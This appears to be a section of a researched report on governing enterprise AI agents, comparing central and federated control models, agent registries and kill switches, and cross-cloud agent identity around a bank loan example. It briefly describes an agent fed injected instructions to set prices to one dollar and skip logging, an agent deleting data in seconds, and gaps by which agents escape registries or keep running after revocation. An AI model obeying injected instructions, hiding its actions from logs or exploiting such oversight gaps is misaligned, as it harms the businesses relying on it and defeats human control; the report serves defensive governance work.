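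### BCG's single control plane

The consulting firm BCG proposes an "Enterprise AI Control Plane" that sits above all of a company's platforms. Teams could build agents with any technology, but every agent would get its identity from one central provider, appear in one registry and follow the same rules while it runs.

A developer fills in a form, and an automated process creates a project from a template with identity, registration and monitoring already connected. The developer adds only the business logic. BCG calls this a "golden path" and says it cuts weeks of setup to a day. When the agent goes live, the registry records its owner, configuration, tools and version. If somebody ignores the template and builds an unregistered agent, the control plane blocks its calls to company systems. The registry also tracks what each agent spends on its language model and can cut the agent off at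 a spending limit.

BCG recommends one central team with the authority to enforce all this, with a leading role for the company's enterprise architects, who plan how its systems fit together. At an unnamed biopharmaceutical company with hundreds of agents, BCG describes how a small team under the head of enterprise architecture set out a 12-month plan. The team started with the most important platforms, whose managers had resisted central governance the most, and involved those managers in the design. BCG gives no before-and-after figures for incidents, costs or registered agents, so it is unclear whether the plan worked.

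### AWS's council and business units

AWS divides the work between a central governance council and the business units. The council sets minimum security standards and owns the company-wide registry. Each unit appoints a governance lead, who sits on the council and is responsible for that unit's agents. Before building anything, a team searches the registry to see whether another unit already has a suitable agent.

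An agent needs no approval from the council if it stays within one unit's data and its failure would affect only that unit, but it still needs a registry entry, an owner and measurable usage. The council reviews any agent that can change data outside its unit or whose failure could harm another unit or an outsider. AWS refines this into four tiers, from personal assistants that cannot write to shared systems to safety-critical and customer-facing agents, which require human involvement and formal certification. An agent moves up a tier if it gains access to another unit's data, and a highly autonomous agent may need closer control than its tier normally requires.

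Before a unit is given more independence, AWS suggests looking for at least two quarters without a critical incident, consistent cost tracking and a registration rate above 90%. The registration rate is hard to check because the unit needs to know how many agents it has not registered. Without a separate search for those, a unit that has overlooked half of its agents could report 100%.

| Task | BCG | AWS |
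|---|---|---|
| Register an agent | The control plane does it automatically at launch | The approved platform or the business unit does it; the council enforces it |
| Approve it | The central team sets standards and builds them into templates; BCG names no approver for individual agents | The council, if the agent can affect others; otherwise nobody outside the unit |
| Pay for it | BCG names no budget holder; the registry enforces spending limits | The business unit, which must justify each agent's cost |
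| Shut it down | The control plane can; BCG does not specify who gives the order | The unit handles its own incidents, the council has a kill switch for company-wide risks, and the named owner retires old agents |

### The loan process under each model

Under BCG's model, the lending department and the risk team would both start from central templates, and one registry would list both agents. If the risk team replaced its scoring agent with an unregistered one, the control plane should refuse the new agent's request for payment histories. That works only if the request passes through the control plane. An agent with its own credential for the Google database could bypass it, much as the PocketOS agent called Railway directly.

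Spending limits could also cause problems. If applications doubled at the end of a quarter and the scoring agent reached its limit, an automatic cut-off would protect the budget but stop the bank's lending. Someone has to decide beforehand which matters more, and BCG does not specify who should do so.

Under AWS's criteria, both agents would go to the council. The scoring agent uses data from elsewhere in the bank and changes a shared customer record, and a mistake by either agent could harm an applicant, who is outside the bank. The federated model therefore also requires central approval for this process. The two models would differ more for, say, an agent that summarises lending policy for loan officers, because the department could launch it under AWS's rules without asking the council.

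Under AWS's framework, the risk team would pay for the scoring agent, although the lending department gets most of the benefit. The risk team might therefore cut back on an agent that the lending department depends on. The risk team would also be the first to respond if scores went wrong. Loan officers would probably notice strange decisions sooner, but they would have to persuade the risk team or the council to stop the agent. The bank could let the lending department pause scoring itself, as long as both teams had agreed how to process applications during a pause.

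### Central or local control

One argument for central governance is that it can reduce waste. AWS describes business units that each build their own purchasing or scheduling agent because none knows what the others have built. Each unit's costs look manageable, but together they can exceed what the company meant to spend. Many companies would probably notice late. In Plumb's figures, 21% of the enterprises relied only on after-the-fact monitoring such as logs and could not stop runaway spending as it happened. The share was only slightly lower among companies with at least 10,000 employees (18%) than among smaller ones (23%).

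Defenders of local control can reply that a shared registry and common cost labels would deal with most of this without central approval of every agent. Some duplication is also deliberate. AWS accepts that units should build separately where regulations or data boundaries prevent sharing.

Conflicting actions are a stronger reason for central oversight. One unit's agent may update a shared system while another unit's agent acts on an older copy of the data. At the bank, the scoring agent might write a new score just as a marketing agent sends the customer an offer based on the old one. Each agent can work as its owner intended, so neither owner has a reason to investigate, and only somebody who can see both agents is likely to find the cause.

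The main argument against central control is that it causes delay. *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), from the technology research firm Frontier, warns against approval committees that become a bottleneck. In an April release, Gartner argues that employees who cannot work with approved tools will probably turn to unapproved ones, which are riskier. AWS and Okta agree, though the most common response among Okta's executives to finding unapproved AI was to block access (35%). A strict approval process can therefore make the registry less complete.

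BCG recommends making the approved route the fastest one, and AWS has the same aim. This seems right for agents that a company builds itself, but by Salesforce's figures those are only about 30% of the total. A template for developers doesn't cover an agent that a sales manager switches on in software the company already has. To find such agents, the central team needs access to each product's settings or an agreement with the people who manage them.

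Central staff are also further from the work. An enterprise architect can see that the scoring agent is registered and within budget, but may not notice that it mishandles seasonal workers' incomes. The risk team is more likely to. Frontier offers a sensible compromise, in which the company checks a credit-risk model and a purchasing agent differently but uses the same definitions of owner, approval and incident for both.

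None of these surveys compares incidents or costs under the two models. Okta's comes closest. It found that 50% of companies with "advanced" governance could revoke an agent's access within minutes, compared with 26% overall. But Okta defined advanced companies as those with automated, real-time access controls, so the difference in speed largely follows from the definition. The comparison also doesn't show whether a central team or the business units operated those controls.

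## Registries and dashboards: Agent 365 and AI Control Tower

A company that wants one list of all its agents has to collect the entries from the platforms that run them. Microsoft's product for this, Agent 365, went on general sale on 1 May 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Administrators can use it to list agents, see some of their activity and, in some cases, block or delete them. Futurum Group's *Microsoft Agent 365 Turns Shadow AI Into a Governed Asset Class* describes it as a bet that controlling agents will be a harder and longer-lasting problem than building them. ServiceNow, whose software large companies use to handle IT requests, sells a competing product called AI Control Tower.

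### Copying an agent from Amazon into Microsoft's list

Agents made with Microsoft's own tools, such as Copilot Studio, join the registry automatically, according to Microsoft's guide to connecting existing agents, so the bank's intake agent would be on the list from the start. The scoring agent runs on Amazon's cloud, so someone has to add it with a feature called registry sync. When Microsoft released a preview of the feature in May 2026, it connected only to Amazon and Google. By June it also covered Salesforce and the data platform Databricks.

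According to Microsoft's June 2026 instructions, an administrator opens the agent list in the Microsoft 365 admin centre, chooses to connect a platform, names the connection and selects Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for building applications on language models. The administrator then picks a region, Amazon's term for a geographical group of data centres, and enters an access key already created on the Amazon side. Microsoft's software checks the key and saves the connection.

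The administrator imports the agents by pressing "Sync agents". Microsoft's software then calls Amazon's listing interface, which Amazon's customers can also call from their own scripts. The permissions that the key needs show roughly what the software retrieves. One lets it list agents, another lets it read the details of a single agent, and four more let it do the same for an agent's versions and the aliases that point to them. The software adds the results to Microsoft's registry, next to the intake agent. A status page shows the date of the last sync, any errors and the number of agents copied.

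The setup form included an option to import agents automatically, but Microsoft planned scheduled syncs for a later release. In June, the Amazon part of the list was therefore only as current as the last manual sync. If the risk team replaced its scoring agent, the registry would keep showing the old one until somebody synced again.

A copied entry also contains no history of what the agent did. None of the ten permissions on the Amazon key gave access to activity logs, so the bank could learn from the June sync that an agent existed but not what it had been doing.

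### Agents that a June sync would have missed

Judging by the form and the permissions, such a sync would miss agents outside the regions, accounts and projects that an administrator has connected. Amazon's interface lists agents in one region at a time. If the bank's connection named Ireland, an agent that a team had started in Frankfurt would stay off the list until somebody added a connection for Frankfurt. The key also belongs to a single Amazon account, and the Google connection named a single project. Large companies often give each department its own accounts, so an administrator would need to know about every account before a sync could find all the agents.

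The permissions also limit which kinds of agent the sync can find. The Amazon permissions cover only agents made with Bedrock's built-in agent feature. AgentCore, Amazon's newer service for running agents built with any software, has its own permissions, and none of them was on Microsoft's list. The bank's scoring agent, which decides who gets a loan, uses an AgentCore gateway and may well run on AgentCore too. If so, the administrator could have followed every step and seen a successful sync without finding that agent. Google's permissions had a similar limit, because they covered "reasoning engines", the technical name for agents in one of Google's managed services. An agent run as an ordinary program on Google's cloud would not have appeared.

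Registries that sync their lists from cloud platforms miss some agents. Amazon lets a program define an agent in the same request that runs it, and this "inline" agent is gone when the session ends. A sync an hour later would not find it, even if it had read a thousand customer files. A sync would also miss an agent on an employee's own computer, like the Cursor agent at PocketOS, because no cloud's listing interface includes it.

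Another restriction at launch was that the product covered only agents acting on behalf of a specific user, as Heil (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Agent 365* a week after the release. The intake agent, which works for a loan officer, would probably have qualified. The scoring agent's position was less clear because it takes its work from another agent.

### The rights behind the list

The Amazon key allowed Microsoft's software to do much more than list agents. Three of its permissions let the software run models and agents, including inline agents, and another let it delete agents. Microsoft wanted administrators to be able to act on agents from its registry and started with deletion. The instructions give no reason for the permissions to run agents, which are not needed to list them.

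Anyone who stole this key could have run models at the bank's expense or deleted its agents, and might also have been able to query an agent that had access to payment histories. Companies buy the tool to find risky connections, but it also added other powerful connections of its own. The Salesforce connection resembled the ones that attackers exploited in the Drift thefts. It used OAuth, with permission to manage user data and make requests at any time. For Databricks, Microsoft asked for an account with administrator access to the workspace.

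Google's side offered a better option, because the administrator could create a custom role that could only list, read and delete agents instead of granting the full Vertex AI Administrator role. MuleSoft's *Adding a Scanner for Snowflake Cortex AI* describes a more careful approach. MuleSoft, an integration company that Salesforce owns, has its own registry that imports agents from Snowflake. Setting up the import requires Snowflake's highest administrator role once. After that, the scanner logs in with a custom role that has only the privileges it needs.

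Deletion is also a crude way to stop an agent. If the alarm was false, the risk team has to rebuild the scoring agent, and if it was real, investigators lose the configuration that might explain the fault. The June key had no permission to pause an agent or change its settings.

### Connected platforms after November 2026

In November, Microsoft (2026) announced in *What's new in Microsoft Agent 365* that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May. This figure counts registrations in one product and probably includes many simple assistants. The registry total on a customer's dashboard includes ready-made agents from Microsoft and its partners. If Microsoft counted the 50 million the same way, one such agent offered to a thousand customers would add a thousand to the figure.

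The same announcement changed much of what the June instructions described. The connected platforms now include AgentCore, Snowflake, Anthropic, OpenAI, Oracle and SAP. Connected agents receive an identity in Entra, Microsoft's sign-in system, on a schedule that ends in December. Supported connections no longer need a stored key that could be stolen, but they still have whatever rights the customer grants them.

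On supported platforms, Agent 365 also shows what an agent was asked, what it did, which models, tools or other agents it called, and whether it succeeded. This would improve oversight of the loan process, because an administrator could see the scoring agent's request for a payment history without opening Amazon's logs. Microsoft labels the new connections a preview and says their capabilities vary.

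| Agents | Listed | Activity shown | Ways to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made with Copilot Studio, Foundry or Agent Builder | Automatically | Yes, from the date the customer activates its licences | Block in Agent 365 |
| Amazon Bedrock, June | After a sync, for the region named | The key had no access to past logs | Delete |
| Google Vertex AI, June | After a sync, for the region and project named | The role had no access to past logs | Delete |
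| Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie, June | After a sync | Microsoft's instructions mention none | Whatever actions those platforms' interfaces allow |
| Connected platforms in November, including AgentCore, Snowflake, Anthropic and OpenAI | After the customer connects the platform | On supported platforms | Revoke the agent's Microsoft identity, once it has one; other actions vary |
| Partners' ready-made agents, such as Box and Canva | When the customer deploys them | Yes | Managed from the admin centre |

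Revoking a Microsoft identity stops an agent only where a system checks that identity. The scoring agent reads the payment history with a Google credential and writes to Salesforce with a separate one. Unless the bank has tied those credentials to the Microsoft identity, the agent could keep scoring loans after that identity is revoked.

This is much easier when the other company cooperates, as the last row of the table shows. Microsoft lists 23 partner products and marks them all as registered and observable, though five were still "coming soon" in June. These partners built support for Agent 365 into their products, so activity records come with the agent. One partner, Kasisto, makes software for building banking agents. Another, Genspark, passes work to other agents inside its own service, so one registry entry can represent several agents.

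In an outside assessment from July, *Agent 365*, Sanfilippo (2026) expected the product to improve but found that some agent activity could be neither controlled nor monitored. Sanfilippo, an analyst who had worked at Microsoft for 14 years, also wrote that connecting agents often takes work from developers and IT staff. The November changes remove some of that work, since syncing an agent from a connected platform requires no changes to its code.

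### What the dashboard counts

The overview screen in Agent 365 gives totals for agents, active users and hours worked, and shows agents that have no owner or that Microsoft's security products flag as risky. Microsoft's June guide to the screen defines these figures in enough detail to show where they could mislead.

An active user is a person who sends an agent a prompt and gets a reply. The scoring agent receives its cases from the intake agent, so it could have no active users even while handling every loan application at the bank. An administrator who sorted agents by number of users to find unneeded ones might put it near the top of the list for removal.

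The count of agents at risk includes only high-severity warnings from three Microsoft products, Entra, Defender and Purview. An agent on another cloud could therefore look safe only because these products have little data on it. Unfinished agents were visible only if someone was building them in Copilot Studio, though a draft can already have access to real data. The screen shows only the five most-used platforms, so administrators have to open the full registry to see the rest. Several measures start when the customer activates its licences, so they don't cover earlier incidents. Microsoft also warns that totals may differ slightly between screens because they come from systems that update at different times.

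Only people in two administrator roles can approve an agent or assign it an owner. A risk manager at the bank might be able to see that the scoring agent had no owner, but would have to ask IT to assign one.

### How AI Control Tower finds and stops agents

ServiceNow, which owns none of the large clouds, starts from a database that many of its customers already use to record their hardware and software and which business services depend on them. Fortune (2026) reports that AI Control Tower, the centrepiece of ServiceNow's May 2026 conference, is a layer on top of this database. That could help administrators see what else stops when an agent does, which a plain list of agents cannot show. An administrator at the bank could see that lending depends on the scoring agent before switching it off, but only if someone has recorded that dependency.

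External agents can connect to ServiceNow in several ways. ServiceNow's *Integrating external AI agents* describes a manual method, in which an administrator stores a credential for the outside platform and a structured description of the information it returns. Another method uses Agent2Agent, an open standard that gives every agent an "Agent Card" with basic details, much like the card Chan and colleagues proposed. Both methods suit agents that somebody already knows about. For wider coverage, ServiceNow relies on connections to other companies' management tools. The trade publication CX Today reports that Control Tower already connected to Microsoft's Foundry and Copilot Studio, and that ServiceNow added Agent 365 in May.

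ServiceNow has also bought Veza, whose software maps which accounts can reach which systems. ServiceNow said in a statement carried by APMdigest, an IT management publication, that this mapping now extends to AI environments on the large clouds. This kind of permissions inventory, which PocketOS lacked, can show what an agent could damage, which the agent's own description may leave out.

The most concrete evidence of what Control Tower can stop is a demonstration at the conference, described by The Letter Two (2026). Someone had slipped a pricing agent malicious instructions to set the shipping price to one dollar and not log its changes. Control Tower detected the instructions and used Veza to show which systems were at risk. The presenter could have let Control Tower respond automatically, but he chose to press a kill switch himself, which used ServiceNow's AI Gateway to cut off the agent's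 models and tools.

The order not to log is a reason to keep records where the agent cannot change them. But the demonstration covered only one agent, in conditions ServiceNow had arranged, and the switch worked through ServiceNow's own gateway. The bank's scoring agent calls its model on Amazon's cloud and fetches data through Amazon's gateway. To get the same protection, the bank would have to route those calls through ServiceNow, or ServiceNow would need the right to stop the agent at Amazon.

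ServiceNow intends to go further. Its announcement promised to detect and shut down agents that exceed their permissions "in real time", and Techzine reported that the kill switch would for the first time work outside ServiceNow's platform, including on systems hosted by other cloud and software companies. Techzine called this ambitious and technically very challenging. The evidence from May suggests that the product can stop an agent behind ServiceNow's gateway, but buyers should ask to see the rest working on their own clouds.

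### Amazon's and Google's registries

AWS Agent Registry is closer to an internal catalogue of approved agents and tools that teams can find and reuse. According to Atlan, the registry automatically collects endpoints from Amazon's gateway and sends a notice whenever an entry changes status. A company can use that notice to start an approval process or call in a human reviewer. At the preview stage, though, the registry was of little use to a bank with agents on two clouds. AWS's *The future of managing agents at scale* listed plans for searching several registries together, usage figures for each agent and connections to other companies' catalogues.

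Google's Agent Registry is part of Google Cloud's "command center", alongside its gateways, which should make it easier to set rules for a registered agent's calls. It would still do little for the loan process, because the bank keeps only data on Google's cloud. The registry could list every agent there and still miss the scoring agent, which runs outside Google's cloud but reads payment histories stored on it. To detect that access, the bank needs Google's data access logs and a record of which outside agent uses which Google account.

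### Finding agents that nobody registered

Unlike a list kept by hand, a sync gets its records directly from the platform, so it includes agents whose owners never filled in a form. It covers only platforms that someone has connected, and much of the growth in agents is elsewhere.

Microsoft's November release can discover agents running on employees' computers, contain what they do and restrict a risky agent without locking out the employee who uses it. *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents In Microsoft 365 Admin Centre* (Nair, 2026) describes how administrators do this in the same admin centre they use for other agents.

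The bank could also look for traces that an agent can't easily avoid leaving. Staff could compare the accounts and roles in Amazon's default log of model calls with the registry. Any that are missing from the registry may belong to an unregistered agent, but they might equally belong to a chatbot or a developer running a test, so someone has to check. Staff could also do a rougher check using the monthly bill, which may be the only clue when a department pays an outside model company directly.

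The same comparison would help the bank check a department's progress towards AWS's 90% registration target, because a second source, compiled for another purpose, gives at least a rough idea of the total.

### Stale lists and rivals' interfaces

An outdated or incomplete list can be worse than none if people trust it. An administrator who sees no Amazon agents may conclude that there are none, when in fact the sync was set to the wrong region. This problem was serious in the June version of registry sync and is less so now, though the newer connections are still previews. A bank can reduce the risk with little effort by showing the date and scope of the last sync next to the total, and by having someone create a harmless test agent in each account to check that it appears in the list.

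The problem grows when registries copy from each other. AI Control Tower connects to Agent 365, which in turn brings in agents from ServiceNow, among other platforms. The scoring agent's entry could be copied from Amazon to Microsoft and then to ServiceNow, with a delay at each step. If ServiceNow also connects directly to Amazon, the agent could appear twice in the same list. Recognising the two entries as the same agent would require a common identifier.

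Cross-cloud registries also depend on companies that compete with their makers. Amazon sells its own registry and has no obvious reason to improve Microsoft's. If Amazon changed its listing interface or limited how often others could call it, entries in Agent 365 would become outdated. But Amazon's customers use the same interface to manage their own agents, so closing it would hurt them first. Customers also decide whether to give Microsoft access. Delay therefore seems a more realistic worry than Amazon blocking Microsoft entirely. When a cloud launches a new service for running agents, every outside registry must add support for it, and agents on that service are missing from the registry until then. For example, Microsoft's June instructions did not include AgentCore, which had been added by November.

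### The cost of leaving

Many companies use several clouds to avoid depending on one vendor, and a single registry could bring that dependence back. Sanfilippo notes that Agent 365 requires licences for other Microsoft products. ServiceNow is open about wanting customers to depend on its platform. Its executive Amit Zavery told Fortune that the data in its platform, from 100 billion workflows a year, "is available only in our platform".

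The list of agents creates little lock-in, since the agents stay where they were and another product could list them again. The information that people have added is harder to move. At the bank, this would include the named owners, the record of who approved the scoring agent and why, and the rules that apply to it. Agents that developers have extended with Microsoft's toolkit for Agent 365 would also need code changes. The bank could keep owners and approvals in its own file and load them into whichever registry it uses, which is tedious but makes leaving much easier.

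### Power over every agent in one console

A console that can stop every agent is an attractive target for attackers. Someone who took over an administrator's account at the bank could block the intake agent, delete the scoring agent and halt lending. One account can also reach beyond a single company. In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) opened a preview that lets a partner, such as an outside IT firm, manage agents from one screen for all the customers that have authorised it. In the Drift thefts, attackers exploited one supplier's access to hundreds of customers.

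In January 2026 the security company AppOmni disclosed a flaw in ServiceNow that let an outsider who knew a user's email address impersonate that user without logging in, then direct ServiceNow's AI agents with the user's rights. If the user was an administrator, the outsider could gain control of much of the customer's ServiceNow system. ServiceNow had fixed most of the systems it hosts at the end of October 2025 and had released updates for customers who run their own. It said it knew of no attacks using the flaw.

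The fault was in ServiceNow's chat and agent features, and AppOmni did not attribute it to AI Control Tower. But Control Tower is part of the same platform, and ServiceNow presented its wider kill switch four months after the disclosure. Each cloud a customer connects adds to what an intruder with administrator rights could shut down or alter.

Defenders of a central console can point out that ServiceNow was able to fix most hosted customers' systems itself before the public knew of the flaw, whereas four separate management tools would have meant four vendors and four sets of updates. Without a console, the bank would still have administrators on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Salesforce, each able to do great damage on one platform, and probably nobody would be watching all of them.

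This reply is persuasive about the list of agents but less so about the off switch, because a thief who can delete agents can stop the business, while one who can only read the list just learns something useful. The bank could give its central connection read-only permission and leave the right to stop the scoring agent with the risk team on Amazon's cloud. Somebody would then have to wake the risk team if the agent went wrong at night.

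## Agent identity across clouds: Google and Microsoft

A log entry is good evidence of what an agent did only if nobody else uses the agent's account. Many agents use an employee's login or share a key with other programs, so the log lists the employee or the key's owner as the actor. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards, South (2025) warns that services often log an agent's request exactly as they would log the user's own.

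### Whose name appears in the log

If the bank's scoring agent signed in to Google's cloud with the account of an analyst on the risk team and read 10,000 payment histories overnight, Google's log would show that the analyst had read them, and the analyst would struggle to prove otherwise. If the agent instead shared a key with a reporting program, the log would show that one of them had read the data but not which one. In either case, the bank couldn't withdraw the agent's access without also cutting off the analyst or the reporting program.

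Agents that operate a web browser are harder still to tell apart from people. They use the same screens and login as the user, so they bypass the checks that services apply to requests from programs. South describes a proposed standard, Web Bot Auth, that would let such an agent cryptographically sign its web requests. The signature would show a website which company's agent is visiting, but not what the user has allowed the agent to do.

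### Google's identifiers and certificates

Google gives each agent on its managed services an account that belongs to that agent alone. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* gives the form of the identifier:

`spiffe://TRUST_DOMAIN/resources/SERVICE/RESOURCE_PATH`

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for naming running programs and proving those names without a stored password. In Google's version, an agent's identifier consists of a trust domain, which contains the customer's organisation number; a service, which is the Google product that hosts the agent; and a resource path, which gives the project, the region and the agent's own ID. Administrators grant permissions directly to this identifier, and can also grant or deny a permission to every agent in a project or organisation at once.

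Google can vouch for the identifier because it runs the machines that host the agent. When a developer deploys the agent, Google issues a certificate, a signed file that links the identifier to a cryptographic key. Each certificate lasts 24 hours, and Google renews it automatically. To read data, the agent also needs an access token, which lasts an hour by default, according to Google Cloud's *Token types*.

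By default, Google binds this token to the certificate's key, so a stolen copy fails on another machine. Customers can turn this protection off if their agents need to share tokens, but Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* strongly discourages doing so.

The identifier belongs to the hosted agent, not to a particular version of its code. A developer can create the identity before adding the code. A log entry therefore shows which agent read a file, but the identifier alone doesn't show which model or instructions the agent was using at the time. South argues that an agent's identity should include its model, version and capabilities, so that a service can be more cautious with riskier agents.

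SPIFFE is also used outside Google. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, reports that the payments company Block runs it in production alongside OAuth. But SPIFFE depends on whoever controls the machines to vouch for what runs on them. South points out that this works poorly between organisations that cannot see each other's infrastructure. Google's agent identities cover only agents on two of its own services, so the scoring agent on Amazon cannot have one.

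### Microsoft's identities for agents on other clouds

When a customer connects agents on other clouds to Agent 365, the agents receive identities called Entra Agent IDs. Microsoft says these IDs let administrators distinguish agents from people in one inventory, assess each agent's risk and set conditions on its access.

An agent identity in Entra has no password or key of its own. Microsoft keeps the credentials in a "blueprint", a template for agent identities that obtains tokens on their behalf. This saves the bank from managing a secret for every agent, but anyone who stole a blueprint's secret could presumably get tokens for all the agents based on it. The blueprint can use a token from another trusted system instead of a stored secret. Each agent identity works only in the tenant (the organisation's own Entra directory) where the customer created it, so the bank's agent couldn't use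 it to enter a supplier's systems.

Microsoft offers two ways for an agent on another cloud to get an Entra token. One is a "sidecar", a helper program that runs beside the agent and requests tokens for it, so the agent's code never handles a credential. The other is federation, in which the agent presents a token from its own cloud and Entra exchanges it for an Entra token. The agent then presents the Entra token to a Microsoft service or one of the customer's systems, which checks the token's signature and contents before granting access.

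Developers must set up both methods, so the scoring agent could receive an Entra identity through Agent 365 but never present an Entra token to any system. The identity would then help administrators keep their list in order, but no system would check it before giving the agent access.

### From an Amazon role to a dataset at Google

The scoring agent still has to prove to Google that it may read payment histories. The bank could store a Google key on Amazon's cloud, but an intruder could copy it. Workload identity federation removes the need for that key. A workload is a running program, and federation here means that Google accepts short-lived tokens signed by Amazon.

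Administrators configure both clouds once. At Amazon, they turn on federation with outside services, which gives the bank's account its own issuer address. They also allow the scoring agent's role, the Amazon identity it runs under, to request tokens. At Google, they register the issuer address as trusted and choose which token field serves as the caller's name. They then give that name permission to read one dataset, the payment histories.

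When a loan application arrives, the agent asks Amazon for a token and specifies who should receive it. AWS's *GetWebIdentityToken* offers two signing methods, but Google accepts only RS256. AWS's *Understanding token claims* defines the token's fields, which are listed below. Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with other identity providers* sets out the checks.

| Field | Value in the loan process | What Google does with it |
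|---|---|---|
| `iss`, the issuer | The address Amazon gave the bank's account | Compares it with the trusted address and checks the signature with Amazon's public keys |
| `aud`, the audience | The bank's federation entry at Google | Refuses a token intended for another service |
| `sub`, the subject | The scoring agent's Amazon role | Turns it into the caller's name at Google |
| `iat` and `exp`, the times of issue and expiry | For example, 10:00 and 10:05 | Requires the first to be past, the second to be in the future, and the gap to be at most 24 hours |
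| `request_tags`, optional labels | For example, the loan application's number | Uses them only if the bank writes a rule for them |

If the token passes, Google returns its own access token, which expires at the same time as Amazon's. Amazon's token lasts five minutes by default and an hour at most. The agent uses Google's token to request the payment history.

The bank restricts Google's token to one dataset through the permissions it has attached to the caller's name. The token itself contains no such restriction, so a careless administrator can undo it by changing those permissions. Google also lets administrators grant access to groups of outside identities, which is convenient but could let other programs from the bank's Amazon account read the same data.

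These federated tokens have another weakness. Google describes them as bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds a copy. The scoring agent therefore has less protection against token theft than an agent hosted by Google, although a thief would usually have only a few minutes to use a stolen token.

### What the two clouds record

Amazon's default log of management events should show that the scoring role requested a token. Google logs the token exchange only if the bank turns on Data Access logs for two services, the one that manages permissions and the one that exchanges tokens. According to Google Cloud's *Example logs for Workload Identity Federation*, the entry then contains both the Amazon role and the name Google gave it. An investigator can use this entry to match the actor across the two clouds' records, which the default logs do not allow.

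Google does not log exchanges that fail because of the caller's mistake, such as an invalid credential, so somebody testing forged tokens would leave no log entry. Successful exchanges can also look like failures, because every entry includes a permission marked "granted: false". Google uses that permission check only to test whether logging is on, and it doesn't affect the exchange.

Reading the payment history creates a separate entry, again if the relevant log is on. Some Google services do not fully support outside identities, so the agent has to take on a Google service account, an ordinary account for programs. The log then generally shows both the service account and the Amazon role behind it.

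If the risk team runs two agents under one Amazon role, their tokens have the same subject and the agents cannot be told apart in Google's log. Giving each agent its own role avoids this with little effort. Matching individual requests across the two clouds is harder. Amazon puts a unique number in each token that would be ideal for linking the records, but Google's sample log entry does not include it. The sample also does not show the token's optional labels, so adding the application's number to the token might not put it in the log.

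### Acting for the loan officer or on its own authority

Google distinguishes an agent that acts for a user, with that user's consent, from one that acts on its own authority. When an agent acts for a user, Google's logs show the identities of both the user and the agent; otherwise they show only the agent's.

South explains how a token can identify both the user, in the subject field (`sub`), and the agent acting for that user, in a second field (`act`). In Amazon's token for the scoring agent, however, `sub` contains the agent's own role. Amazon can add an employee's ID if the employee's Amazon sign-in started the session, but the loan officer signed in to Microsoft.

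| Step in the loan process | Identity the next system can verify | Is the loan officer still visible? |
|---|---|---|
| The officer asks the intake agent to process a form | The officer, and the intake agent if Microsoft's token names both | Yes |
| The intake agent sends the case to the scoring agent | The intake agent, if it presents a token | Only if that token also names the officer |
| The scoring agent asks Google for the payment history | The scoring agent's Amazon role | No |
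| The scoring agent writes to Salesforce | The application whose credential it uses | No |

The officer's identity is therefore lost at Amazon, when the scoring agent requests a new token in its own name. The intake agent could write the officer's name in its message, but the scoring agent could not verify it. A mistake by either agent, or hidden instructions in an applicant's document, could change the name.

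South proposes that the last service in the chain should be able to verify every step back to the user, and that each step should narrow the permissions. For example, the officer may be allowed to see all the branch's customers, while the intake agent passes on access to one applicant and the scoring agent gets only that applicant's payments.

One way to do this is to have a central server issue a narrower token at each step. This makes access easier to withdraw, but it adds delay and every system must trust the server. Newer token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent narrow its own token and pass it on without contacting a server. That is faster, but if the officer withdraws permission, there is no clear way to reach all the copies agents have already passed on.

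An agent that always acted for a user would not suit the bank either. A nightly review of existing loans runs without a user, and a long task may still be running when the officer's token expires. The officer may also lack the right to read raw payment histories, and would then be unable to delegate it to the agent. But an agent with broad access of its own can reveal things the user should not see. Even if the bank bars officers from looking at colleagues' finances, an officer might learn about them by submitting a colleague's name for scoring. South recommends keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who receive its output.

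For this process, it seems best to let the scoring agent read the history on its own authority, return only the score and record which officer asked for it. The bank would then need the officer's verified identity to refuse improper requests and to investigate them later.

The bank can arrange this more easily than a group of companies could. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, separates systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those that several organisations share. The loan process is the simpler kind even though it uses four vendors, because the bank owns both agents and can change the settings on each side. If the bank rented the scoring agent from a credit bureau, it would need the bureau's agreement to pass on the officer's identity or to stop the agent.

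### What revoking the Entra identity stops

Suppose the scoring agent uses its Entra identity to look up applicants in one of the bank's own systems. The risk team has separately given the agent's Amazon role permission to call a language model and request tokens for Google. The agent then starts giving wrong scores, and an administrator revokes its Entra identity.

Entra stops issuing tokens to the agent, so the agent loses access to Microsoft services and to the bank's lookup system. A token the agent already holds may work until it expires, if the receiving system checks only the signature and expiry time. Amazon does not check the agent's status in Entra before letting the role call the model or request tokens for Google, so the agent can keep scoring loans unless it needs the lookup.

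This arrangement is normal. Microsoft's guide to securing agents on Amazon requires both an Entra tenant and an Amazon account with access to the model. *Entra Agent ID Across Clouds*, a series of technical articles, describes such an agent as having to satisfy two separate issuers, Entra for the company's own systems and the other cloud for the model.

| Action | What it stops | What can continue |
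|---|---|---|
| Revoke the Entra identity | New tokens for Microsoft services and for the bank's systems that rely on Entra | Model calls at Amazon, reads at Google and writes to Salesforce |
| Remove the Amazon role's right to request outside tokens | New exchanges with Google | Model calls, and reads with a Google token already issued, for up to five minutes by default |
| Remove the role's permission on the Google dataset | Further reads of payment histories, even with an unexpired token | Model calls, and scores based on histories already fetched |
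| Revoke the Salesforce credential | New scores in customer records | Model calls and reads at Google |
| Stop the agent at Amazon | Everything the agent itself does | Use of any token that somebody has copied |

The best response to a faulty agent is to stop it at Amazon. If somebody has stolen its credentials, the bank also has to remove the agent's permissions at Google, because Google cannot revoke a federated token after issuing it. Google's own agent tokens have the same limitation and last an hour by default. Even a five-minute wait may be too long, since the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

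The bank could instead make the agent's access to Amazon depend on its Entra identity. *Entra Agent ID Across Clouds* describes a design in which the agent's helper program presents an Entra token to Amazon and receives a temporary session under an Amazon role. Revoking the Entra identity would then prevent new sessions, but the current one would run until it expired. Revocation would cut off the agent's access only if it had no other route to its Amazon permissions, such as a role Amazon assigns when it starts the agent or another credential Amazon accepts from the same machine.

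Linking the clouds this way carries the same kind of risk as a central console, because an intruder who controlled Entra could also gain access to Amazon. An Entra outage could also halt lending. Having a reliable way to stop an agent that decides on loans probably justifies these risks.
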